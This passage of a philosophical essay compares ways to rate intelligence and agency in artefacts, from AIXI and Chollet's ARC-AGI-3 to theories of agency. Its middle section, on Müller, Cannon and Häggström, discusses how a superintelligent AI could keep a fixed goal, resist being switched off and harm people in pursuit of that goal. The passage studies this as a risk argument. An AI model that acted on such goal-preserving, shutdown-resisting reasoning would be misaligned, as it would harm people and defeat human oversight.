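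Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the reference machine was simple. Switching reference machines changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can imitate the other by running a translation program. But each extra bit halves a weight, so a translation program of only 10 bits could change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

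Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem is about as bad as it could be. They used a slightly different version of the measure, but their argument carries over easily to the example. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need infinite computation.

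The choice of weights can make AIXI look stupid. One possible weighting gives 99.9% of the total to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. The other environments share the rest. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while anything that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This weighting is allowed because the only mathematical requirement is that every environment has some weight. Cutting the ordinary weights to a thousandth of their original size is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to every ordinary program.

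The same trick can also raise a policy's score. Leike and Hutter described, for any computable policy, an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives no further reward after the first departure from it. If that environment has enough weight, the best plan is to follow the policy, which therefore scores close to the maximum. Their own example was the policy "do nothing", so on a suitable reference machine an unused tool, such as a pair of scissors in a drawer, could be rated as almost maximally intelligent.

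Leike and Hutter agreed that their machines were unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness that would rule such machines out. They discussed an attempt by Markus Müller (a different Müller from the critic of AI risk) to identify natural machines by how easily machines can imitate one another, which failed because the calculation never settles on an answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but somebody has to choose the standard machine. This test might also fail to exclude the machine that favours doing nothing, because Leike and Hutter's upper bound on the length of the imitating program grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, and few policies are simpler than doing nothing.

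*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) discusses a more promising candidate requirement, symmetry. Suppose that rewards can be negative, and that every environment has a twin of equal weight in which every reward has the opposite sign. A thermostat does not register rewards, so it behaves identically in both environments and its scores cancel to zero. Scissors and a finished Go program that no longer learns also score zero. Only something that responds to reward can score above zero. Symmetry therefore stops "do nothing" from getting the top score, but it also makes the measure useless for comparing most tools, which people build for one purpose and do not expect to discover another.

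*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) instead suggests treating the dependence on the reference machine as a feature. There may be many kinds of intelligence, and a reference machine on which chess has an especially short description would give a measure of chess intelligence. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) goes further and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. This measure is easy to calculate and makes the choice of weights explicit.

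Barack and Jaegle (2022) argued in *Extended Intelligence* that even Legg and Hutter's score measures only one task, which is doing well on their particular weighted collection of environments. Suppose one system scores 1 and 0 on two tests, and another scores 0.5 on both. The systems tie if the tests have equal weight, and one of them wins under any other weights. There is no further fact about which is more intelligent.

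This seems right, but it does not make every comparison arbitrary. If one system does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it ranks higher whatever the weights. For example, a thermostat that keeps the room within half a degree of the target beats one that drifts by five degrees, provided the owner wants a steady temperature and nothing else differs. The weights matter when each system does better than the other in some environments, as is usually the case with a thermostat and a Go program.

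### Müller and Cannon on means and ends

Even a perfect choice of weights would leave out something that many people count as intelligence, because the reward in each environment is fixed in advance and the agent can only pursue it. Müller and Cannon's foot soldier has the same limitation, and they use their general to illustrate what is missing. They reconstructed the argument they criticised, that AI threatens human survival, as follows.

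1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon accepted both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, since a superintelligence is something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every kind of thinking. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal. The argument is invalid because the word changes meaning between the premises.

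Müller and Cannon then tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a being that far exceeded people in thinking should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A superhuman Go program is no danger while it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take a wider view and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. They asked why a program that could realise this could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They thought it was arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

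The example of the general is of limited help because all her reframing serves a goal that someone else has set. She may give up a battle to win the war, but she does not ask whether the war is worth winning. She looks more widely for means than the foot soldier does, which is a different ability from judging ends.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström replied that both premises of the argument need only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways a superintelligent machine might keep a bad goal: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the result. Häggström dismissed the first because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything that people can, and the last because an AI's goal is simply whatever it acts to achieve. He thought it an open question how often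 such a machine would reflect on its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake.

Most of his case concerns whether a machine would revise its goals. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might, for example, consider preserving ecosystems instead. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that standard it should nearly always keep the goal it has. An exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopted the new goal, and promised it a huge number of paperclips if it did. The first machine would then change its goal, but only because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

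The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had the goal of simply maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

He also answered the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player that cares only about Go could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. But to that player "negative utility" means fewer wins, and in that sense the claim is false if killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged. Not accepting a false claim doesn't make the player less intelligent, just as nobody is less intelligent for not concluding that the moon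 is made of green cheese.

This part of the reply is weak because a superintelligent machine would know what people mean by such words and could agree with them in that sense. Häggström's better answer is that the machine could agree and not care. It might accept that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or cause a great loss of happiness, and do it anyway, much as someone can know what etiquette requires and ignore it.

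Häggström argued that the truth about morality would stop the machine only if three things held: there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He was sceptical of it but admitted that, if it holds, most of his reasoning about goals fails. He also admitted that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, since it assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out. He concluded that uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk from AI but does not remove it.

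Häggström seems to be right on the main point, that taking a wide view of means does not force anyone to review their ends. AIXI, for example, considers every computable environment, including those in which someone can switch it off, yet, as Müller and Cannon themselves noted, it cannot revise what it is rewarded for. Nobody can build AIXI, but its definition is consistent, so there is no contradiction in combining a wide view of means with fixed ends. The line that Müller and Cannon found arbitrary separates facts about what will happen from judgements about what to want.

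The reply is less convincing as a prediction about real machines. The paperclip machine keeps its goal because it compares all its options by a single fixed standard. A machine whose aims fit together badly, as people's do, might have no such standard, and its goals could shift as it thought about them. Häggström suggested that people are flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent. That may be true, but he gave no reason to expect that machines will be free of the same confusion. He did mention a possibility raised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that a machine's goals might drift until they reach one of several stable end points, depending on where they started.

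### Is skill at given goals only part of intelligence?

Häggström also claimed more broadly that it makes sense to view all intelligence as instrumental, since he could hardly name any aspect of it that would not serve some goal. His answer to Lindenfors shows why this claim is hard to test. Whenever a system abandons a goal after reflection, someone can say that it was following a deeper goal all along. Working out which goals are worthier then counts as an instrumental task, but Müller and Cannon had the same task in mind when they spoke of general intelligence, so the two sides would be describing the same ability in different words.

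Tools lack a person's ability to look beyond a given task. A navigation program, for example, finds the quickest way to drive to the airport. A taxi driver who hears when the flight leaves might point out that the train would be faster, or that the passenger has already missed her plane. The driver considers more than the route but still serves the passenger's goal. A friend might question the goal itself by asking whether she should be moving abroad at all.

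Legg and Hutter's measure can account for the driver's ability, because an agent that does well in many different environments has to notice which facts matter in each. It cannot account for the friend's question. Much of the difference between ordinary tools and people is therefore breadth, which an instrumental measure can rate. Müller and Cannon allowed that general intelligence might include instrumental intelligence, so even on their view a Go program could have part of what people have. It is reasonable to call that part intelligence, as long as the rating comes with a list of the goals it covers.

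A tool's inability to question its goals is not always a fault. A thermostat that could judge whether heating was worth the money might be more intelligent, but its owner would have to persuade it to turn the heating on.

### Succeeding when motivated

Performance on a test is evidence of intelligence, but people also consider someone intelligent when she is doing nothing. Barack and Jaegle therefore define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. Fragility is also a disposition, since a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, a good mathematician keeps her ability when she is asleep, and that ability includes solving problems she has never seen.

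This view requires some minimum level of ability. Barack and Jaegle say that a rock is not extremely bad at tennis, because it does not play at all. Scissors in a drawer likewise have no ability at all, though Legg and Hutter's formula gives them a small positive score.

Barack and Jaegle explain the disposition more fully in a footnote, where they say that an intelligent agent performs a task successfully when it is motivated to do so and the conditions make success possible. The clause about motivation is necessary for people. An adult who lets a small child win at chess has not become a worse player, and a bored pupil who leaves an exam paper blank may know all the answers.

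Taken literally, the clause excludes most artefacts. If being motivated means wanting something, a simple thermostat is never motivated, and it makes little sense to ask what it would do if it were. Barack and Jaegle hold that we should judge a thing's dispositions by the thing as it actually is. An imaginary unbreakable glass would survive a fall, but that is irrelevant to whether real glasses are fragile. By the same standard, how an imaginary thermostat with desires would behave is irrelevant to judging a real one. This reading makes desire part of the definition of intelligence, so a device without desires does not count as intelligent, however well it performs.

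A looser reading keeps the purpose of the clause, which is to separate being unable to do something from not trying to do it. For an artefact, the equivalent of trying is being switched on and set to the task. A calculator in a drawer gives no answers, but this does not make it bad at arithmetic. In the Turkish school experiment, GPT Tutor was instructed to withhold answers, so the fact that it did so does not show that it could not produce them.

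On the looser reading, the motivation usually belongs to the user. This fits Barack and Jaegle's main thesis that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, never to the agent alone. They compare it to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not separately. Scissors have a disposition to cut when someone closes them on cloth, but only a tailor with scissors has a disposition to cut out a sleeve. The thermostat needs less from its user, who sets the dial and may then forget it for months.

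A Go program comes closer to meeting the clause by itself. Such programs typically have one part that estimates the chance of winning and another that searches for moves that raise the estimate. An engineer could reverse the aim, and the same search would then look for moves that lose. The program's skill is thus partly separate from its goal, as it is in an adult who loses to a child on purpose. In a simple thermostat, skill and goal are barely separate. Turning the dial changes the target by a few degrees, and reversing the switch breaks the thermostat, so that it heats rooms that are already warm. Reversing the Go program's aim would also show that it has no stake in winning, since nothing in it would resist the change. Anyone who thinks motivation requires a stake will therefore still say that the program is only switched on, not motivated.

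## Computational intelligence, or rating an artefact by how it gets its results

Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on what a system does, so a program that works out its moves and a huge table that lists the same moves get the same score. Some AI researchers think this leaves out something important. Sutton (2001), in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, complained that his field applauded any complex system that worked well, even if it worked mainly because its designers had a clever idea about one problem. He thought it also mattered how the system was made.

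McCarthy's definition of intelligence, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", partly accounts for how an artefact gets its results. To apply it, we have to separate the computation behind a success from everything else that contributed, and then decide whether every kind of computation counts as intelligence.

### The computational part

In a later commentary on the definition, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020), Sutton repeated his view that whether a system has a goal depends on the observer. In his terms, a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. Someone repairing a thermostat has to think about its switch and wiring, so for that person the thermostat has no goal.

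This makes intelligence relative to the observer too. In one of Sutton's examples, a weak player does best to assume that a chess computer is trying to win. Its programmer, who knows that it does not look far ahead, may find it easier to predict and beat by thinking about its mechanism. For the programmer, the computer then achieves no goals and so has no intelligence. McCarthy avoided this result because he was willing to call a program somewhat intelligent even when people understood its mechanisms well.

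Sutton's early essays also suggest a rough test for the word "computational", which is whether a system turns large physical events into small differences that are easy to redirect, then uses those to control something large. He called a thermostat slightly mindlike because it turns the temperature of a whole house into a small movement of metal, which tips a drop of mercury and starts a furnace. He thought eyes, brains and muscles work in much the same way.

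A hammer drives a nail without computing anything. A half-kilogram head moving at 8 metres per second carries 16 joules of energy, and if the nail stops it within 2 millimetres, the average force is 8,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car. Mass, speed and hardness account for all of that, and the carpenter decides where to strike.

A walking toy is a harder case. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer showed that a pair of legs with no motor and no controller could walk steadily down a shallow slope. The legs swing like pendulums, and gravity replaces the energy lost at each footfall. Their shape and weight correct small stumbles over the next few steps. A motorised robot might need a computer to work out the same corrections, so its walking would count as partly intelligent while the toy's would not. Some roboticists, including Rolf Pfeifer, call what the toy's legs do "morphological computation".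 The term may help an engineer who wants to use fewer electronic parts. But if every helpful shape computes, so does a hammer's, and McCarthy's definition no longer excludes anything.

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, tried to exclude mere strength with a formula that scores a system by how much it raises the chance of valid outcomes that would otherwise be rare. Raising the chance of such an outcome from 1% to 50% scores (0.50 − 0.01) / 0.01, or 49. Chattopadhyay proved that a system cannot score highly through strength or randomness without an accurate internal model of the rare outcomes. The proof assumes that a system cannot make a rare outcome more likely unless its model identifies that outcome. The score also depends on the baseline. The walking toy scores zero if the baseline is what its own parts do when left alone, because they already walk, but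 it scores highly if the baseline is the same parts thrown together at random, which would very rarely walk.

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. Its scales mark each number at a distance proportional to its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. To multiply 2 by 3, the user lines up a length of 0.301 with a length of 0.477 and reads off the number at 0.778, which is 6. The rule supplies the scales and does the adding. The user moves the slide, reads the answer and places the decimal point, because 2 × 3 and 20 × 3 give the same reading. So the slide rule has a computational part, but the user does some of the computing, whereas a calculator does all of it once the keys are pressed.

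A Go program's success also comes almost entirely from computation, but McCarthy did not think that more computation meant more intelligence. He wrote that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and estimated that beating a world champion this way required examining 200 million positions per second. If a computer needed far more computation than a person to do equally well, he concluded that its designers did not understand the mechanisms that do the task efficiently.

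Sutton drew a different lesson from the same history. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, he recalled that all the enormous effort researchers had put into building human knowledge into Go programs proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs could search on a large scale and learn by playing against themselves. The two views are compatible, because Sutton was writing about how to build strong programs and McCarthy about how to understand intelligence. But if McCarthy was right about chess, two equally strong programs can differ in intelligence even though both get all their strength from computation, and McCarthy's definition gives no way to compare them.

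### Searle's wall

A slide rule multiplies only because people take its lengths to stand for numbers. The American philosopher John Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that all computation is like this. He claimed that nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1, so an observer has to assign those labels and could assign them to almost anything. He wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

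Hilary Putnam had published a similar argument in 1988. In a simplified version, a program goes through state A, then B, then A again over three seconds, while the molecules of a wall go through three different arrangements. If we label the first and third arrangements A and the second B, the wall has gone through the states that the program requires. With a long enough list of labels, the wall would also match one run of WordStar. Dretske had argued that a calculator's symbols mean nothing to the calculator. If Searle was right, there is not even a fact about whether the calculator contains symbols, and anyone could find as much computation in a hammer as in a Go program.

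David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that such labels cover only what actually happened, whereas a program also determines what would have happened with other inputs. A device that adds two single digits has to handle 100 possible pairs, and one set of labels must give the right sum for all of them. Someone who labels a wall's molecules after the event can match one case, such as 3 and 4 giving 7, but has no reason to think that pushing the wall differently would have produced the right sum for another pair.

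Chalmers found that this condition was not enough, because an object with a suitable clock and dial could meet it for some very simple kinds of program. He also required the separate parts of a program's state, such as the digits in its memory, to correspond to separate parts of the object. An ordinary wall does not come close to meeting both conditions for a word processor.

Searle had already accepted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall. His deeper point was that an observer still assigns the labels. The circuit that computes "and" or "or", depending on which voltage stands for "true", partly supports him, since it meets Chalmers's conditions under both labellings. But Chalmers could accept that a circuit computes two things at once, and ratings of computational intelligence would be worthless only if everything computed everything.

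In *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) and later work, Gualtiero Piccinini argues instead that a thing computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule, and the rule depends on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. Walls do not compute, because their function is to hold up roofs. For the same reason, a wall cannot get a sum wrong the way a malfunctioning calculator does when it shows 9 for 4 + 4. The account also seems to exclude the walking toy, because its function is to walk, and that requires physical legs with weight, while a calculator could multiply just as well with gears. A slide rule plausibly does compute, at least in a user's hands, because its function is to multiply and it can be made of any material that keeps its length.

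An artefact's functions come from the people who make and use it, so Searle could say that this account still depends on an observer. It does, but the observer has much less freedom than before. People gave the calculator its function, but nobody can make it run WordStar just by describing it differently.

### Block's list of conversations

A machine that clearly computes may still do so unintelligently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine and has to tell which it is. Programmers first list every sensible conversation that fits in the time allowed. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and sends the next reply. When the judge types again, it finds one that begins with all three messages so far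 and sends the fourth.

The machine would converse as well as the people who wrote the list. It would also meet the condition about other inputs, since it has a reply for anything the judge might have typed. But Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. McCarthy, however, had written that a machine that passes the Turing test should certainly count as intelligent.

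Block's machine would be too large to build. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculated that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block's claim was about what intelligence is, so it does not depend on whether the machine could be built, but the machine's size matters for judging real ones. A real machine that converses well at length, on subjects the judge chooses, cannot be relying on a list alone, so its conversation is good evidence that it has some better mechanism, and McCarthy's verdict still holds as a practical rule.

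### Memorising and knowing

Choi also proposed a formula that distinguishes a list from a better mechanism:

I = log₂ N / C

- N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs. Outputs are independent if none of them helps to predict another.
- C is the length in bits of a complete description of the system, including its program and stored data.
- I is what Choi calls intelligence density.

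The formula is mostly useful for showing how density changes as the task grows. A system memorises if its description grows with the number of its outputs, and it knows if its description stays the same length while that number increases without limit.

Choi's main example is multiplication. A times table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits. The school algorithm uses that table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting up numbers, for a total of 800 bits, and it can multiply numbers of any length. A times table alone would have to grow to cover longer numbers.

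| Digits in each number | Times table, bits | Times table, density | Algorithm, bits | Algorithm, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0.0095 | 800 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 140,000 | 0.0001 | 800 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 20 million | 0.000001 | 800 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 40 trillion | 0.000000000001 | 800 | 0.050 |

Each entry in the larger tables here has enough bits for the largest product. Choi allows only 7 bits per entry for two-digit numbers, but 99 × 99 is 9,801, which needs 14. Choi also counts every pair of numbers as a separate output, even though 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both give 12, and the single-digit table has only 37 different answers. Neither point affects the trend.

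For single digits, the table rates slightly higher because the algorithm's extra rules are not needed. For two-digit numbers, the table is 175 times as long as the algorithm, and for six-digit numbers it would take up about 5 terabytes. The algorithm needs more working space for longer numbers, but Choi does not count that space as part of a system's description. People need working space too, since someone who can multiply long numbers with pencil and paper will usually fail without them, despite following the same rules.

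Whether a calculator knows arithmetic then depends on how it works inside. A circuit with separate gates for each binary digit needs twice as many gates to add numbers twice as long, so its density stays roughly constant. Choi says that such a circuit computes without knowing, whereas a program that applies one rule to each digit in turn does know addition. Both devices give the same answers to eight-digit sums, so someone using them for that would not notice the difference.

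The definition of knowing also does not require correct answers. A program that added when asked to multiply would still meet it, because the program would have a short description and endlessly many outputs. Choi accepts this and treats correctness as a separate, task-dependent matter. Density is not a sensible way to rank whole systems by intelligence. Choi puts the human brain at about 10^14 bits, so its density at any one task is far lower than that of an 800-bit algorithm, and describes this as a tradeoff for being able to do many things.

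The difference between a list and a rule matters to users when conditions change. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, compared three very simple programs that received two bits each round and then chose an action. Only one bit determined the right action. One program learned that rule, another memorised all four combinations, and a third used only the irrelevant bit. In training, the first two were right every time and the third half the time. Djordjevic then estimated how well they would do across 1,000 environments with between one and four irrelevant bits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule learner scored 1.00, the memoriser 0.54 and the third program 0. This is unsurprising for such simple programs, but nobody could have told the first two apart by their training results.

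### Chollet on skill and learning

The multiplication algorithm counts as knowing multiplication in Choi's sense, but it never learned it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so we can learn little about a system from its skill alone.

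Chollet's measure rises with the skill a system reaches and with how different its tasks are from anything it has met before, and falls with the built-in knowledge and practice it needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 2 million, the first is far more intelligent. A pocket calculator is highly skilled at arithmetic, but it has no intelligence on this measure because its designers put in all that skill and it acquires none of its own. The same is true of a Go program that no longer learns.

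Chollet also devised a test, now called ARC-AGI. In the early versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet (2026) introduced a third version, ARC-AGI-3, made up of small games that have no instructions and involve no language or specialised knowledge. The player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

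ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, went through 160 recorded attempts to try to find out why. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In one common kind of failure, a model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

Scores then rose quickly, partly because of changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record of its play. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. By the autumn, the newer GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9%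 with one called a Provider Adapter, according to EconoTimes (2026). In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter. The best entry in that year's public competition, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with software that can run offline.

OpenAI's two settings seem fair, since people also remember the first level of a game when they play the second. But a gap of 37 percentage points between harnesses means each score measures a model and a harness together.

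According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, these scores measure both whether a system finishes a game and how many actions it takes compared with people. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. But once a leading model had understood a game, it generally needed about as many actions as a person.

The results show that the best current systems can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people can. They do not show that the models' training as a whole was efficient, because the test does not count the vast amount of text and practice that went into a model beforehand. Chollet's 2019 measure would count whatever part of that was relevant, though the test's designers tried to keep that part small by making the games new. Early in 2026, someone could have cited this test as evidence that AI systems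 had skill but hardly any intelligence in Chollet's sense, but it now supports the opposite conclusion about the best of them.

### Ng's calculus solver

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. The definition makes no reference to learning. To measure this ability, someone chooses judges, either people or programs, and compares each judge's scores for the originals with that judge's scores for the new examples. The system's error is the largest gap for any judge. Suppose the concept is pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. If the judge with the largest gap gives real frames an average of 0.90 and a program's pictures 0.85, the program is intelligent at that concept to within 0.05.

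Ng's example of a narrow system is a small program that solves calculus problems. Its solutions are as good as valid mathematical results, so it is extremely intelligent at calculus, probably more so than most people. It does not matter that the program is not conscious and cannot learn. Ng also allows systems that rely on memory, so Block's machine would qualify as intelligent at conversation.

Ng treated learning as a separate ability to move from one set of concepts to another. On this view, Chollet's measure rates learning. Much of the disagreement about the calculus solver is therefore about which of the two abilities should be called "intelligence".

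Copying is a more serious problem. If a system returns the examples it received, every judge must give the copies the same scores as the originals, so the error is zero. By this measure, a good photocopier would be almost perfectly intelligent at any concept that fits on a sheet of paper. Ng could require the new examples to differ from the old ones, but the formula does not. The calculus solver would meet that requirement, because it has to produce solutions that nobody gave it.

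### Choosing a rating for a purpose

An engineering firm choosing a calculus solver mainly needs to know how often its solutions are correct. A test like Ng's would measure this, provided the problems were new to the solver. If the engineers will also enter much longer expressions than any tried before, they need to know whether the solver applies general rules or looks up stored answers. Choi's distinction is useful there, together with a check that the rules are right. If the firm wants a program that can learn an unfamiliar kind of mathematics from a few worked examples, the solver's past accuracy will not help much, and a test closer to Chollet's would be more useful.

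McCarthy's definition is more useful to an artefact's designers than to its buyers. If a robot keeps dropping cups, it may have a bad program or slippery fingers, and only a bad program counts as a lack of intelligence. The designers can test which is at fault by giving the robot better fingers without changing its program.

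## What agency requires beyond intelligence

Rating a system's intelligence, whether by its results or by how it gets them, does not settle whether the system acts or merely produces outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in a very broad sense, agency is almost everywhere, because anything that causes a change in something else acts on it. In this sense, acid acts on metal and scissors act on cloth. Philosophers usually mean something narrower by agency, but they disagree about what else it requires.

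### Action caused by intentions

The standard theory explains action by the agent's intentions, so applying it to a machine requires deciding what would count as an intention in a machine. Functionalists answer that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. For example, the belief that there is beer in the fridge is a state that typically results from seeing the beer and, combined with wanting a beer, typically leads a person to go to the fridge.

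Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, used a functionalist test from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. It has three conditions:

- The system has states that represent how things are in its environment.
- It has states that specify how it requires things to be.
- It can process both and intervene when the environment does not match the requirement.

Köhler argued that AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, meets all three conditions. It keeps track of the position, aims at a won game and chooses moves that tend to lead there. Scissors meet none of the conditions. A calculator may represent numbers, but it has no state that specifies how anything should be. A thermostat is a harder case, because its metal strip, dial and switch seem to meet all three conditions if these are read literally. Köhler remarked that the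 conditions are easy to satisfy.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a higher bar than Dennett, who treated success in predicting something from the intentional stance as what makes it a believer. List treats that success only as evidence, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He would describe a system as choosing between options only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than other descriptions do. A thermostat fails this test. List thinks a chess computer fails too, because we can describe it as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next, without mentioning choice.

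List's argument is stronger for the thermostat, whose whole rule fits in one sentence. The only short way to state a chess computer's rule is to say that it plays the move with the highest value, and those values reflect what counts as winning. List conceded in a footnote that a description that needs those values may not have eliminated choice. The same applies to a Go program, so Köhler's verdict on AlphaGo Zero seems better if functional roles are enough for agency.

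The main doubt about a language model in a loop is whether it has stable beliefs. It may answer the same question differently when someone rewords it, and some critics conclude that it only reproduces statistical patterns in text. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who replied that accurate beliefs might well help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. Their finding supports the first condition, but it does not show that a model requires the world to be any particular way.

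### Having something at stake

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency without referring to beliefs or intentions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that an agent marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues thought that clocks and robots also get their identity from the people who use or observe them. They argued that this cannot be true of an agent, because the observer who draws the boundary is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on forever. But this regress would stop if people defined themselves and then drew the boundaries of robots, so it shows only that some agents must define themselves.

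Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. It is surprisingly hard to say what this involves. Supplying the energy is not necessary, since a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do not settle the matter either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with the world:

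dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change in response to the states of both. In the third, the agent itself alters some of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver does this when she uses her leg muscles to go from standing on solid ground to free fall. After that, gravity affects her just as it affects the person who slipped.

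Normativity means that the agent acts according to a goal or norm of its own and can fail to meet it, as an animal can fail to find food. A planet's motion does not qualify, because a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of physics. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they are not actions because they serve no norm of hers. A kitten has a norm of staying at a temperature it can survive, but when its mother warms it, she is the one acting to meet that norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

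The bacterium's norm comes from how it maintains itself. Food powers the chemical reactions that rebuild its membrane and drive its swimming, and swimming brings it more food. If this cycle stops, the bacterium falls apart, so it ought to keep the cycle going for its own sake. A thermostat that leaves a room cold has failed its owner, but the cold doesn't harm the thermostat. The Brains Blog's *Perceiving Plants* similarly contrasts a plant with a water wheel, which may have the goal of powering a mill but does not aim to maintain itself.

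Barandiaran and colleagues use a living cell as their main example of an agent, but they do not require metabolism. Under their full definition, an agent must have a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down separately, and it must adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help sustain some of those processes. They suggested that patterns of brain activity or social habits might qualify. None of the five test cases qualifies. A language model's loop runs only while people maintain the computers, and it is unclear whether the individual would be the model, a single conversation or the whole service.

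A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger is harder to exclude. Its charge powers the driving, and the driving restores the charge. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply, as they say in a footnote, that the regulation has to come from the system as a whole and not from a part that applies a fixed norm regardless of the system's state. A battery monitor set to 15% looks like such a part. But agency would then depend on how widely control is spread through a system, which is difficult to measure.

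The researcher Simon McGregor objected in 2016 that the three conditions are hard to express mathematically. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026), he proposed identifying agents by how an outside observer can interpret them, and later formal tests developed this approach. Ohmura and colleagues replied that predicting what a system will do is different from discovering the mechanism that makes it act.

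### Running alone and adapting

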